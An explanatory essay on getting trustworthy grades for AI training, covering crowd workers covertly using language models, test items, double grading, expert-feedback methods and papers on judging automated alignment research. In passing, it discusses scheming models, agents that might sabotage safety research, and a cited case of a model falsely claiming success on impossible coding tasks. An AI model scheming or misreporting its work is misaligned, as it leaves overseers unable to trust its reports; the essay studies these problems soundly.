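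*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a larger study by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues on another platform, Prolific, tested whether buyers can stop workers from using language models. The researchers randomly divided 720 workers into groups. Without any restrictions, about 28% used a model. When the researchers asked workers not to and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy, the share fell to 16%. Asking workers afterwards did not reliably detect use, since only 11 of the 31 workers whose pasted text or implausible speed revealed it admitted to using a model.

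Checking the quality of the work won't necessarily expose the practice. Summaries that the program attributed to a language model kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people, and the model-attributed summaries were also more alike. A buyer who just wants a good summary may not mind. But if a developer pays a doctor to grade a model's answer and unknowingly gets another model's opinion, the reward contains none of the doctor's knowledge.

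There is much less evidence about specialists. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them doing so, but gave no figure. The 2023 estimates can't be applied to specialists, since they cover workers who wrote summaries for about $15 an hour and had no professional reputation at stake. Since 2023, however, models have become better at many specialist tasks, which makes using them more tempting and harder to detect.

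### What the buyer's controls can catch

Time-tracking software can show that a contractor was away from the keyboard or had a chatbot open, but not whether someone who looked at an answer for 40 minutes thought about it. It also won't detect a chatbot on a phone. Stricter rules can hide evidence. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that a buyer who disables copying and pasting can no longer use pasted text to identify cheats. Accusations can also be wrong. Dagens PS reports a worker's complaint of losing an account and $3,000 in pay over cheating the worker denied.

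A buyer can also mix in test items, questions with known answers that look like the rest of the work. Suppose a grader has to get at least nine of ten hidden items right, and the items are independent:

| Grader | Accuracy on test items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careless specialist | 70% | 15% |
| Careful specialist | 90% | 74% |
| Someone who copies a model's verdicts | 95% | 91% |

The test works well against carelessness. But once a model is more accurate than specialists on the hidden items, graders who copy its answers have an advantage. The hidden items must also have known answers, so a grader can do well on them and still misjudge the harder cases for which the developer needed a specialist.

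In double grading, two people assess the same answer independently. If each misses 20% of serious errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same error 4% of the time. If both consult the same model or learned the same mistaken rule in training, they can miss close to 20% together, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. Requiring both to approve also discards more good work. If each wrongly rejects 10% of sound answers, and these mistakes are also unrelated, the pair will reject 19%.

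Some developers now openly give graders a model's suggestions. They can measure how much the suggestions sway graders by also collecting unaided judgements. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for example, five people labelled each quotation without help, and others labelled it with a model's suggestions on the screen.

Expert time is scarce, so a developer may want to use it only on difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement between language models to find these cases for a labelling task. A small amount of expert input helped the models revise the labelling instructions, and the revised instructions outperformed ones experts had written by hand. Having experts edit or verify the revisions directly seemed a poorer use of their time. With this approach, nobody checks the cases where all the models agree and are wrong.

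### Getting more from scarce feedback

Training can require far more grades than specialists have time to give. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied work that an expert can judge well, but only for a small share of what the model produces. Their method has a cheap grader, based on the same model as the one in training, which learns from the expert as training proceeds:

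1. The model trains on the cheap grader's scores.
2. Training stops when the expert's grades start to fall, which is a sign of over-optimisation, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. The expert writes critiques of the model's latest answers and usually scores them.
4. The researchers update the grader with these critiques, and training resumes.

Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. To set a ceiling, they trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which raised the expert's average grade by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows what share of this gain each method achieved (the performance gap recovered) and how many fewer expert grades it needed.

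| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader alone | 8% | 39% |
| Updating the grader's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining the grader on critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Retraining it on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

When the cheap grader was used alone, the model quickly over-optimised against it and its performance declined. The figures of 8% and 39% overstate the results, because Ye and Benton used the expert's grades to pick a version of the model from before the decline.

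New instructions, usually rubrics, helped the grader with the stories but made little difference with the research plans. After the first update, further rubrics added little. These results are less encouraging than Gunjal and colleagues', possibly because most of these rubrics applied to every story rather than to a single question. However, separate rubrics for each story also brought little improvement.

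Retraining the grader worked much better, and the written critiques were essential. A grader that learned only to predict the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update. A grader that learned from critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both. Unlike a score, a critique may identify a specific flaw, such as an ending that contradicts the opening, which the grader can look for in other stories.

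The feedback also had to be recent. When Ye and Benton restarted the story model's training from the beginning, graders given critiques of its later work recovered the whole gap. A grader given only the untrained model's stories didn't, because those stories lacked the faults that training produces.

The savings would be large if they carried over to human graders. Direct training on the stories took roughly 150,000 expert grades. If a human editor spent half an hour on each story and charged Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, those grades would cost about $8.3 million. A twentieth as many would cost about $420,000.

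However, the "expert" was a stronger language model, not a human. It was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans. Ye and Benton chose this arrangement to imitate people who are more capable than the models they train. The study therefore covers scarce expert judgement, and they did not claim to address the case in which an expert can't judge the work.

Recovering 100% of the gap means only that the model scored as highly with Opus as it would have if Opus had graded everything. Opus could still overrate certain kinds of answer. Human critics would probably also be less consistent than a single model, whose repeated scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

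### Research that specialists misjudge

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when the experts themselves are often wrong. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its co-authors include Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the original debate proposal. The paper focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. This excludes many open-ended tasks, since people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, and usually good writing, without being able to define either.

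Bowkis and colleagues' main example is a plan to have AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe. The agents would end by estimating the probability that the new model isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

Nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal. Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose that scheming and not scheming seem equally likely at first, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or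 about 1,000 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds at only about 2 to 1. The overall estimate could therefore be far too confident even if every paper reported its own uncertainty correctly.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research:

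- Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
- Agents that share the same training are likely to share errors, so their papers are less independent than those of different research groups.
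- They can produce more papers than people can review carefully, with more hidden connections between them.
- Some arguments about very capable systems may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

Other sciences have survived poor judgement because later experiments corrected it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. If people misjudge a dangerous AI system, they might discover the mistake only after a company has deployed the system.

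Bowkis and colleagues think better judging would help, but doubt it would be enough. Developers could select and train reviewers, make the key decisions in a piece of research easier to see, or organise structured discussions among experts. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two further approaches.

An agent could learn on a related task that people can judge, in the hope that the skill carries over. For instance, it might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict their results.

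The alternative is scalable oversight, but even when a procedure breaks a judgement into smaller ones, experts will still disagree about some of them. Bowkis and colleagues also object that existing procedures mostly assume the smaller judgements combine like steps in a proof, whereas a safety estimate has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. The debate experiments barely addressed this problem.

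The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often expert reviewers miss errors in AI research, but it cites evidence that models misreport their work. For instance, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts at impossible programming tasks. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which experts could still judge open-ended research done by an AI. They found two groups with machine-learning papers that were not yet public, one about controlling the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 a research question from each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing power for experiments. Members of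 the two groups then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident in both verdicts. The agent handled the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but it dropped promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions that the results didn't support. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

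These reviewers were unusually well placed to judge because they had spent months working on the same questions. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were so clearly poor that this possible bias made little difference. The reviews took days, which is partly why the study covers only two papers. Specialists could hardly produce thousands of such reviews to use as rewards in training.

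AI reviewers might be a cheaper source of judgement. The agent regularly sent its drafts to a second agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the second agent listed the serious faults alongside minor ones, and mostly rated the papers weak rejects when the experts thought they were much worse. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

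The study does not contradict Bowkis and colleagues, who were worried about research that looks good but is wrong. Experts could easily see the faults in these papers, and the agent had not trained on the reviewers' verdicts, so it had no chance to learn what they overlook. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another would try to find them with an agent's help.
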